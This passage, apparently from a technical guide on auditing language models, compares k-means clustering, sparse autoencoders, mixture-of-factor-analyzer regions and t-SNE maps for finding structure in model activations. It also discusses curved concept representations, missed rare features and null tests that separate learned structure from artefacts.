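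One reader repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small with 3,072 clusters. K-means explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with 32 active elements explained about 95%. The SAE's code also holds far more information. Recording one of 3,072 clusters takes about 12 bits, while recording which 32 of 3,072 elements are active takes about 250 bits, not counting how strongly each one is active.

The author concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs. On a logarithmic plot, k-means and the SAEs fell roughly on one line, with reconstruction improving steadily as more units became active. A sudden improvement once several elements could be active would have been evidence for sums of features, while k-means matching the SAEs would have been evidence for groups. The author also thought that the SAEs might be weak, and that it mattered more how well the model works when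 it runs on the reconstructions, which the experiment did not measure. A reader added that small models may mostly represent individual tokens, which are easy to cluster, so k-means could do worse than SAEs on larger models.

The author also tried k-means on random data and tentatively reported a similar score, 70% to 85%, from code that nobody had checked. If that is correct, k-means can score this well on data with no groups. But the figure can't be right for noise that varies equally in all 512 dimensions. A standard bound from information theory limits the share of variance that k clusters can explain in new data of this kind to 1 − 2^(−2 log₂k / d), which is about 4% for k = 16,384 and d = 512. To reach even 70%, the noise would have to be concentrated in about 16 dimensions or fewer. Either the code had a bug, or most of the random data's variance lay in a few directions. Real activations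 can also have a few oversized dimensions, and in that case a high score is little evidence that the clusters fit the other dimensions well.

### What one label per token loses

Explained variance doesn't show which properties of a text survive when each activation is reduced to a single group. Rumbelow tested this more directly with classifiers that predict properties such as a text's topic, sentiment or language. One classifier received the average activation over a text's tokens. The other received only the share of tokens that fell into each region of an Exemplar Partitioning dictionary, so each token counted toward a single region.

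| Regions | Accuracy relative to the full activations |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

With 203 regions, each token's region can be recorded in fewer than 8 bits, while the original activation has 2,304 numbers, so 82% is a good result for so much compression. The percentages somewhat overstate the results, though, because they include accuracy that guessing would achieve. Accuracy was 78.6% with the 203 regions and 95.9% with the full activations. If guessing gives 50%, as it does when half the texts have the label, the 203 regions retain only about 62% of the improvement over guessing, and the 20,295 regions about 80%.

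Much of the loss appears when the classifier can combine several units. With one region, it scored 64.1%, almost the same as the 65.2% it scored with one number from the raw activations. With five regions it scored 70.8%, compared with 78.0% for five numbers. This fits the colour example, in which regions mostly repeat the strongest property and carry little information about the weaker ones.

Averaging over a text probably hides some of the loss for individual tokens. A text may mention its topic at one token and reveal its tone at another, so the labels together can record both even if no single label does. Changing the model's activations through a single region is harder still. On a test of changing one attribute of an activation while preserving the others, the 203 regions scored at most 0.06 out of 1 for changing the intended attribute.

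Most regions also have no close match among SAE elements. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that scored highest for each region with the 100 that scored highest for each element of an SAE on the same layer. With 203 regions, about one in five had a close match. With 20,295 regions, about one in nine did, and only 7% of the SAE's elements had a close match among the regions. Rumbelow cautions that this doesn't prove either method misses what the other finds, because the same concept can be divided in different ways.

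### An older contest on photographs

Clustering has outperformed sparse autoencoders before. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each method learned 1,600 units from unlabelled 6-by-6-pixel patches. A linear classifier then predicted each photograph's category from the units' outputs across the whole image.

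K-means reached 77.9% accuracy and the sparse autoencoder 73.4%. With 4,000 units, k-means reached 79.6%, better than any previously published result on these photographs. But this version of k-means could use several centroids to represent each patch. It gave each centroid a score equal to the patch's average distance to all centroids minus its distance to that one, with negative scores set to zero. For a patch at distances 2, 3, 5 and 6 from four centroids, the average is 4 and the code is (2, 1, 0, 0). About half of the units were active for any patch. With ordinary k-means labels, which would give this patch the code (1, 0, 0, 0), accuracy fell to 68.6%, below the autoencoder's.

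K-means did much worse without whitening, a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixels and gives every direction the same variance. On NORB, a second collection of images, all these methods scored between 96.2% and 97.0%. Coates and colleagues attributed the high accuracy mainly to using many units and sampling patches densely, and less to the learning algorithm.

A follow-up study explained why the same centroids could do so well or so badly. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, learned dictionaries in several ways and combined each one with several ways of computing codes. The soft threshold in the table subtracts a constant from each element's match with the patch and sets negative results to zero. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

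| Source of the dictionary | One active element | Soft threshold | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means with variable amounts | 71.4% | 78.9% | 78.7% |
| Sparse coding | 70.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 68.8% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Patches picked at random | 70.1% | 78.1% | 76.6% |
| Random numbers | 65.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

Allowing only one active element lowered accuracy by six to nine points with every dictionary, while the first four dictionaries differed from one another by less than three points. K-means therefore did poorly on this task because of its one-label code, and its centroids made a good dictionary. However, randomly picked patches did almost as well, so high accuracy does not prove that a dictionary has captured real structure.

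The same distinction helps explain why Exemplar Partitioning did better on AxBench than in the tests with text classifiers. On AxBench, Rumbelow scored each text by the highest similarity between any of its tokens and the chosen region's mean, without using region labels, so a token could count towards a concept even if it belonged to another region. An auditor can do the same with k-means by treating the centroids as directions and comparing every activation with all of them.

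## Curved structure and methods that combine groups with directions

K-means works best when a property sorts activations into separate groups, and dictionary learning when properties combine by addition. Concepts such as temperature, colour and the day of the week fit neither description well, because their values run along a scale or around a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for sentences that differed mainly in one such value. Days of the week formed a circle, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it.

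### Why some concepts form curves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to the text that models learn from. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the number of months between them. To see why this produces a circle, give each month an angle, 30 degrees after that of the month before. Suppose that the similarity of two months (the dot product of their vectors) is the cosine of the angle between them. By a standard identity,

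cos(a − b) = cos a · cos b + sin a · sin b

The right-hand side is the dot product of (cos a, sin a) and (cos b, sin b), so two coordinates per month are enough to reproduce every similarity. These points lie on a circle.

Any similarity that depends only on distance around a cycle is a sum of cosines that complete one, two, three or more waves per cycle, and real similarities need more than one of these cosines. Each cosine adds its own pair of coordinates, and the first pair traces a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that the similarity of months falls off roughly exponentially with distance. For a cycle with many points, this makes the variance of the nth cosine proportional to 1/(1 + π²n²σ²), where σ sets how slowly similarity falls off. At σ = 1, the first cosine has 3.7 times the variance of the second, so the circle dominates. A scale with two ends, such as years of history, gives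 an open curve on which the higher-frequency cosines appear as ripples.

The predicted shapes matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model. In word vectors of moderate size, the months still formed a circle after every sentence that mentioned two months was removed, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. A circle can come from the statistics of text, so finding one doesn't show that the model computes with it.

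### A circle under each method

Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. K-means with k centroids cuts it into k equal arcs, each extending an angle of π/k on either side of its midpoint. The centroid of an arc lies inside the circle. Its distance from the centre is the average of cos θ over the arc:

r = (k/2π) ∫ cos θ dθ, from −π/k to π/k, = sin(π/k) / (π/k)

The mean of all the points is the centre of the circle, so the total variance is 1. Replacing each point with its centroid leaves an average squared error of 1 − r², so the explained variance is

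r² = (sin(π/k) / (π/k))²

For points spread evenly around a circle, four centroids explain 81% of the variance, eight explain 95% and 16 explain 99%. With eight, every point in a 45-degree arc gets the same label, so the labels don't show where a point lies within its arc or that the arcs form a ring. An auditor could work out the ring from the distances between centroids, but only after picking out these eight from perhaps thousands.

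A dictionary can reconstruct the whole circle exactly with four elements, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), or right, left, up and down. If Monday is at 0 degrees and the other days follow at equal intervals, their codes are:

| Day | Right | Left | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0 |
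| Friday | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Saturday | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

No element corresponds to a single day. "Up" is most active on Wednesday, so someone reading its top examples might label it "Wednesday", although it is also quite active on Tuesday. "Left" is equally active on Thursday and Friday. However, adding a second circle to track months as closely as weekdays would raise the number of centroids to 8 × 8 = 64 but add only four elements to the dictionary.

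If the dictionary has room for seven elements, feature splitting can give each day of the week its own element. The elements are then easy to label, but the order of the days appears only in the angles between the elements.

### Whether weekdays fill the circle

These calculations assume that activations occur all the way around the ring, which may not be true for weekdays. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the activation of a weekday token along it in equal steps. When they did this at layer 2, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states.

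The gaps between days could still be meaningful if, for example, Monday evening lay between Monday and Tuesday. Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When a prompt asked for a time of day, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than into the gap.

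In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. To remove the influence of the surrounding text, Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each weekday, and subtracted their average activation. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. K-means with seven centroids would describe these corrected activations well, but an auditor can make the correction only for a concept whose possible values are already known. Continuously varying properties such as colour may behave differently, and Gupta and colleagues leave them to future work.

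### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a curve if one small group of dictionary elements reconstructs every point on it. The group can have at most as many elements as the flat space containing the curve has dimensions, so at most two for a circle. Because codes can't be negative, two elements are enough only if an offset shifts the circle so that both codes stay positive.

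In tiling, different elements cover different stretches of the curve. In the cleanest form of tiling, called shattering, each stretch has a single element that is rarely active with the others, as when every weekday has its own element. In dilution, several overlapping elements are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, each randomly oriented in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of four points, each from a different shape. TopK SAEs with 512 elements came closest to capture when k was about 4. With a smaller k, unrelated shapes shared elements, and with a much larger k, the SAEs diluted the shapes. Even k = 4 was a compromise, because it usually takes more than four numbers to specify a point on each of four shapes.

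The researchers then examined five types of SAE trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. For each curve, they added elements one at a time, most useful first, and measured how much of the curve's variance the elements explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of elements exceeded the number of dimensions the curve needed, a sign of dilution. On the curve for years, some elements responded to years ending in a particular digit, while others responded to a particular decade. These SAEs explained more than 85% of the variance in the model's activations, so a good overall score can hide this fragmentation. Elements can also tile a single curve in many equally good ways, which may be one reason SAEs trained from different seeds learn different elements.

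### Grouping the elements of a dictionary

If a dictionary spreads a curve over many elements, clustering the elements may put it back together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used the following procedure:

1. Connect every pair of elements whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster.
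2. Run the SAE with only one cluster's elements switched on, which gives a partial reconstruction of each activation.
3. Plot the partial reconstructions and test whether they form a single feature that needs more than one dimension.

The test rules out properties that only share a cluster. Latitude and longitude, for example, count as two features because they can vary independently. Dog breeds that never occur together also count as separate features. A circle passes the test because its two coordinates constrain each other (if one is 1, the other must be 0) and both are usually non-zero.

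The search found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and one for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. Engels and colleagues also altered such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results indicated that the models use them to answer questions such as what day is two days after Monday. Gupta and colleagues cite later work showing that a model can represent a cycle as a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

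Grouping by cosine similarity works only if the SAE has many elements pointing in neighbouring directions. It would never connect "right", "left", "up" and "down", whose cosines with one another are 0 or −1. Grouping by how often elements are active together does connect them. Suppose weekdays make up 1% of tokens and fill the circle evenly, so that each of the four elements is active at 0.5% of tokens. "Right" and "left" are never active together, but "right" and "up" are both active at 0.25% of tokens, a hundred times the 0.0025% expected by chance.

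Bhalla and colleagues used patterns like these to recover groups. They recorded only whether each element was active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often element i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the link between elements i and j after taking all the others into account. Jᵢⱼ is positive for elements that tend to be active together and negative for elements that exclude each other. A clustering algorithm then groups elements with strong links of either sign, because capture produces mostly positive links, shattering produces mostly negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture.

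In a comparison with nine elements, three each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising links separated the groups clearly, while cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one element is active given that another is, worked about as well as the Ising links. On a whole dictionary of 32,768 elements, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The evidence for this group is a co-activation pattern and a plot, with no test of its effect on the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call recovery from existing SAEs unreliable, because elements that serve several purposes blur the groups.

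Clustering can also give an auditor a coarse overview of a dictionary. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped about 16,000 elements for Gemma-2-2B by how often they were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens. When they used two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Elements in the same group also tended to point in similar directions. A classifier predicted an element's group from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. With so many elements, even a weak pattern would be easy to distinguish from chance, so this figure is a poor measure of the pattern's strength.

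Li and colleagues had less success searching for repeated relations. If a model has a direction for "capital of", then Vienna minus Austria should resemble Bern minus Switzerland. They ran k-means on the differences between pairs of elements and found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, part of the problem was word length, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. Clear clusters appeared once they removed such distractions, but their removal method needed word pairs already sorted by relation.

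### Regions with their own axes

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, build groups and directions into one model from the start. Their mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical method from the 1990s, describes an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centroid, the ten columns of Wₖ are axes specific to that region, z is the position along those axes, and ε is noise. On the circle, four regions with one axis each would explain about 99% of the variance, compared with 81% for four plain centroids, because each axis roughly follows its arc and z gives a point's position along it.

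Training begins with centroids from k-means. It then adjusts the centroids, axes, noise and region sizes together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Each activation can belong partly to several regions, in shares given by

Rₖ(x) = πₖ pₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x)

where πₖ is the overall share of activations in region k and pₖ(x) is the probability density that the region gives to x. This helps with the earlier example of a broad group from 0 to 10 next to a tight group around 12. Give the broad region a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the tight one a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and both the same overall share. K-means assigns a point at 9 to the tight group, but the mixture assigns it almost entirely to the broad region. A point at 10.5 belongs 74% to the broad region and 26% to the tight one.

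Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One narrow region contained the word "National", and its axes separated sports leagues from political bodies. A broader region covered film genres. Complicated concepts still spread over several regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, so an auditor may have to combine neighbouring regions.

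SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than the mixture in eight of 12 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions came from layer 8 of Llama, where even k-means with 1,000 centroids had less than a third of the SAE's error, so that SAE was probably a poor match for the data. K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a mixture with the same number of regions. A mixture that Bhalla and colleagues trained explained only about 55% of the variance.

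The mixture did better at localisation, which means finding the part of an activation that holds a particular piece of information and changing the model's answer by altering that part. The information was either a fact about a place or the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Information | Gemma, SAE | Gemma, mixture | Llama, SAE | Llama, mixture |
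|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

The comparison favours the mixtures because Shafran and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's own prompts, while the SAEs were large general-purpose dictionaries. The regions also mattered less than they appear to in the table. A single region with the same number of axes did just as well on the facts about places, though it reached only about 35% on answer position.

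To test steering, the researchers pushed the model towards a concept as it continued the words "I think that", and another model rated the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The mixture's median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method. The interventions also differed, in that the researchers moved the activation part of the way to a centroid with the mixture but added an element's direction with an SAE.

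The widest gap was in interpretability. Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations per method into the parts that the method adds together, and measured what share of the total length came from interpretable parts. The average was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for SAEs, but this gap may be due as much to the different tests used as to the methods. The mixture has only two main parts, the centroid and the position within the region. Graduate students accepted the position as interpretable if an activation and its ten nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the ten farthest activations mostly lacked. For an SAE, a language model checked whether the published description of each active element fitted the text. A poor description therefore counted against the SAE even if the element was coherent, whereas the mixture's positions needed no description in advance.

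The mixture handles rare activations poorly. If no region fits an activation, the mixture still assigns it to the best available one and reconstructs it badly. An auditor who examines only the regions could therefore miss rare behaviour, so the activations with the highest reconstruction errors might also be worth reading.

### A dictionary small enough to read in full

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* uses very small TopK SAEs to sort sentences of written reasoning into kinds of step. It averages the activations over each sentence, assuming that a typical sentence involves one to three kinds. A language model then names each SAE element based on the 100 sentences that activated it most and 100 random sentences from the same cluster.

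To choose the size, the researchers asked a language model to sort sentences using the names, then scored its accuracy and confidence and how distinct the names were. The scores rose with the number of elements but began to level off at 10 to 20, and the final dictionaries had 5 to 15. This is the elbow method again, and it leaves the same room for judgement. The small size made the categories stable, with about 93% of the elements in a 15-element dictionary matching between runs with different seeds.

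The researchers also tested whether the categories affect behaviour. An SAE's directions explain variance but may not influence the model, so they trained a separate steering vector for each category. They applied these vectors to models that had not yet had reasoning training, using the SAE to choose the category at each step. On mathematics problems, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap to versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In two of these models, choosing categories at random reduced the figure from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. For models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the method closed only 11% of the gap. The categories are weighted towards mathematics. A dictionary this small would also probably miss a rare kind of step, because a few unusual sentences add too little to the total variance for the dictionary to include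 a separate element for them.

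## Missed structure and false structure

K-means and SAEs have a fixed number of units, and training tends to place them where they reduce the average squared error most. This makes them more likely to miss rare patterns, which may be what an auditor needs to find. Methods that create units based on distance tend to miss weak features instead. All of these methods can also produce groups or directions that give no information about what a model has learned.

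### Why squared error neglects rare patterns

Suppose a pattern occurs in one activation in 100,000 and adds a vector of squared length 4. A dictionary element for this pattern would reduce the average squared error by

0.00001 × 4 = 0.00004

Now take a pattern that occurs in one activation in 100 and that the dictionary already represents roughly. If another element would reduce the squared error by 0.1 at each occurrence, the average saving is

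0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

This is 25 times as much, so if there is room for only one more element, refining the common pattern gives the lower error.

K-means can also miss a rare pattern, because giving it a cluster may reduce the objective J less than splitting a common group would. Suppose the rare pattern occurs ten times in a sample of a million activations, and the mean of those ten lies at a squared distance of 4 from the mean of the 10,000 activations that would otherwise share their cluster. By Ward's formula, giving the ten their own cluster reduces J by about 40. Splitting a common group of 10,000 reduces J by 1,000 if it lowers the squared distance by an average of 0.1 per member.

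An L1 penalty makes the rare element even less worthwhile. In the SAE loss given earlier, the penalty is 2λ times the amount, so at λ = 0.5 it equals the amount. The best amount for a pattern of length 2 is then 1.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5. The loss at each occurrence falls from 4 to 1.75 instead of to zero, so the average loss falls by only 0.0000225.

Collecting more of the same text doesn't help, because the pattern stays equally rare. A larger dictionary may help eventually, but splitting common patterns can use up many of the extra elements first. The auditor can also choose text in which the pattern is more common. If it occurs mainly in answers about trade disputes, it might appear in one of every 1,000 activations from a collection of such answers. The saving would then be 0.004, which is more than the saving from the refinement above.

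### Weak features and threshold clustering

Exemplar Partitioning doesn't minimise an average, so a rare pattern can get its own region if it lies beyond the distance threshold from every exemplar and appears before construction stops.

Weak features are harder for this method. Take two perpendicular features, one with weight 10 that is always present and one with weight 1 that is sometimes present. The activations are (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the cosine between them is

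100 / (10 × √101) = 0.995

The angle is less than 6 degrees, so only a very fine threshold would separate them. SAE training strongly favors representing this difference. If the weaker feature is present half the time, a dictionary element for it can reduce the average squared error by 0.25, over 6,000 times the reduction from the rare pattern.

An auditor may miss a weak feature even when the threshold is fine enough to separate it. Rumbelow gives the example of a feature for grammatical role that always accompanies a stronger one for the word itself. Fine regions may separate the roles within each word, but a label based on what a region's members share may still name only the word. Rumbelow suggests subtracting a region's nearest neighbours and labelling what remains, but has not tested this.

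Two-dimensional maps can also miss clusters. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) describes many cases where t-SNE fails to show real clusters. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) ruined a correct map of two clusters by adding one point at the mean of the data. The squared distance between two data points is, on average, twice the squared distance from a point to the mean. In high-dimensional data, nearly every pair is close to this average, so the added point can become the nearest neighbour of almost all the others. Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can never show one point as extremely far from all the rest. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside the main groups.

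### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial activations to measure how many features SAEs miss. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The most common features occurred in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 elements and a target of 20 active at a time.

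All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

The rare features have little effect on explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues spread feature frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the rarest half of the features account for about 0.7% of all occurrences. An SAE could miss all 1,600 of them and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

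Rarity doesn't explain all the failures. In another version of the test, every feature occurred in one activation in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active elements leaves less room for alternative solutions.

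BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did much better in the earlier test by Tang and colleagues, recovering about 85% of the features. That test had 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, so the directions overlapped far less. Nobody knows which test better resembles a real language model. Both tests leave out many of the correlations between real features. TopK again did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark that includes such correlations. With 20 active elements, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest element was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs.

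### Clusters in data without groups

K-means divides data into k clusters whether or not the data contain groups. Suppose the data are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. With k = 2, k-means cuts the line in half and puts the centroids at 0.25 and 0.75. Halving the length of an even spread reduces its variance to a quarter, so the two clusters explain 75% of the variance, close to the 74% explained by the two clusters in the earlier six-point example.

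The silhouette score doesn't reveal the problem either. It averages about 0.63 for the two halves of the line and 0.51 for the six points. It can compare values of k, but it is undefined for k = 1, so it cannot show that the data are best left undivided.

The gap statistic does allow that answer. It compares the data with reference data that have no clusters, usually points scattered evenly over the same range:

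Gap(k) = average log J of the reference data − log J of the real data

The method selects the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the next one, after an allowance for random variation. For example, suppose half the data are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 and the other half from 0.8 to 1. With many points, the values are:

| k | J per point, real data | J per point, reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
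| 1 | 0.1633 | 0.0833 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0208 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0093 | 1.49 |

The method selects two clusters. For the evenly filled line, the real and reference data are alike, so the gap is about zero for every k and the method selects one cluster.

Evenly scattered data is a weak reference for activations because activations vary much more in some directions than others. A stricter reference is random data from a normal distribution with the same mean, variances and correlations as the activations. The Pythia-70M experiment's tentative k-means score of 70% to 85% on random data illustrates why the choice of reference matters.

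Beating even this reference doesn't prove that separate groups exist. Four clusters explain 81% of the variance for points spread evenly around the edge of a circle, where there are no gaps, but only about 64% for a round normal cloud. An auditor can look for gaps directly by projecting the members of two neighbouring clusters onto the line between their centroids. The density of the projected points should dip in the middle if the groups are separate, but not if k-means has divided a continuous cloud. This check needs activations that were not used to fit k-means, because in thousands of dimensions even noise can look separated along a line fitted to it.

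### Clumps on a t-SNE map

A t-SNE map can show strong clusters in data whose points are almost equally far apart. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the map stays the same even when C is large enough to make the distances almost equal.

Suppose points are 1 unit apart within two groups and 3 units apart across them, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances about 31.6 and 31.8, which differ by only 0.4%. The average silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.004, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same two clusters.

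Bergam and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 200 points that were all the same distance apart. Different changes to the squared distances, each of at most 1%, produced strikingly different maps. They also altered a real data set on 2,638 cells. The altered version had much weaker clusters, but its map was nearly indistinguishable from the original's.

The researchers chose the small differences in these data sets deliberately, but points of pure noise in many dimensions are also nearly equidistant. For independent normal noise in 1,000 dimensions, distances between points typically differ from their average by only about 2%. A map may therefore turn accidental differences into visible clumps. An auditor can guard against this by calculating the silhouette score from the original activations, not from positions on the map.

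### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

A plausible label can make an SAE element look like a discovery about the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, one of which kept the trained embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for each token). As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that a word had no consistent representation.

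A language model labelled 100 elements from each SAE, then judged whether the highlighted tokens in further examples matched the labels. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar. The label scores differed more in the smaller models.

A random network can still give the word "file" a recognisable activation wherever the word appears. An SAE can learn an element for that word, and its label will be accurate, but the element reflects the text and the network's design, not anything learned in training. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve sparse structure already present in text, or make activations sparser themselves. Their toy models gave some support to both explanations.

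Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* thought the result was better evidence about the scoring than about SAEs. One argued that elements for single tokens are the easiest to label, and pointed out that Anthropic had already tried random weights. That experiment, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), used a one-layer model. Many of the elements responded to single tokens. Others responded to arbitrary-looking parts of familiar contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not explain these convincingly.

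Some measures do separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each element's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the element's total activity that falls on token t. An element that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers. In random models it tended to be lower and did not show the same rise. However, the control with random inputs also had high entropy, so a high value doesn't prove that an element represents something abstract.

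*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million elements from five models and found that single-token elements were concentrated in the first layer. So a large share of single-token elements in a late layer would be a reason to distrust a high average label score.

Retraining the SAE from different seeds also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this with a trained GPT-2 and a random one in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Many dictionary elements reappeared in nearly every run on the trained model, but few did on the random model, even though label scores could be high for both.

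Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score is not enough evidence that an SAE has succeeded. They don't conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues ran a different null test, using trained models but preventing parts of the SAE from learning. One baseline had fixed random dictionary directions, and another had fixed random encoder directions. In a third, each dictionary direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

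They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first two were explained variance and label accuracy. The third, probing, used the single most relevant element to detect a property such as a person's profession. The fourth, causal editing, tested whether changing elements could alter one fact without disturbing others. For example, an edit might make the model answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

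These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE with about 74,000 elements, trained on the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Dictionary near random start | Fixed random dictionary | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Label accuracy was 0.87 for the best baseline and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The paper's summary compares the SAE with the best baseline for each measure. The baseline and SAE scores were 0.79 and 0.85 for explained variance, 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline in the table achieves all three of these baseline scores.

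The fully trained SAEs still had an advantage. Across 30 comparisons on two models, they explained significantly more variance in all 30, were significantly better at probing in 21, and were significantly better at causal editing in 20. When the probe could use five elements, the best baseline in this setting fell further behind, scoring 0.80 against the SAEs' 0.85.

The baseline that stays near its random start can still learn a good deal about feature directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced explained variance to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68.

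Both baselines with a restricted dictionary have a fully trained encoder, which determines the texts that activate each element. Labels describe those texts, so training can produce coherent labels even when the dictionary directions are poor. The baseline with a fixed encoder is a stricter test of the labels. Only about 30% of its elements had a label accuracy above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

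Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their results still mean that an auditor cannot treat good scores on these measures as proof that the individual directions match the model's features.

### Null tests for an audit

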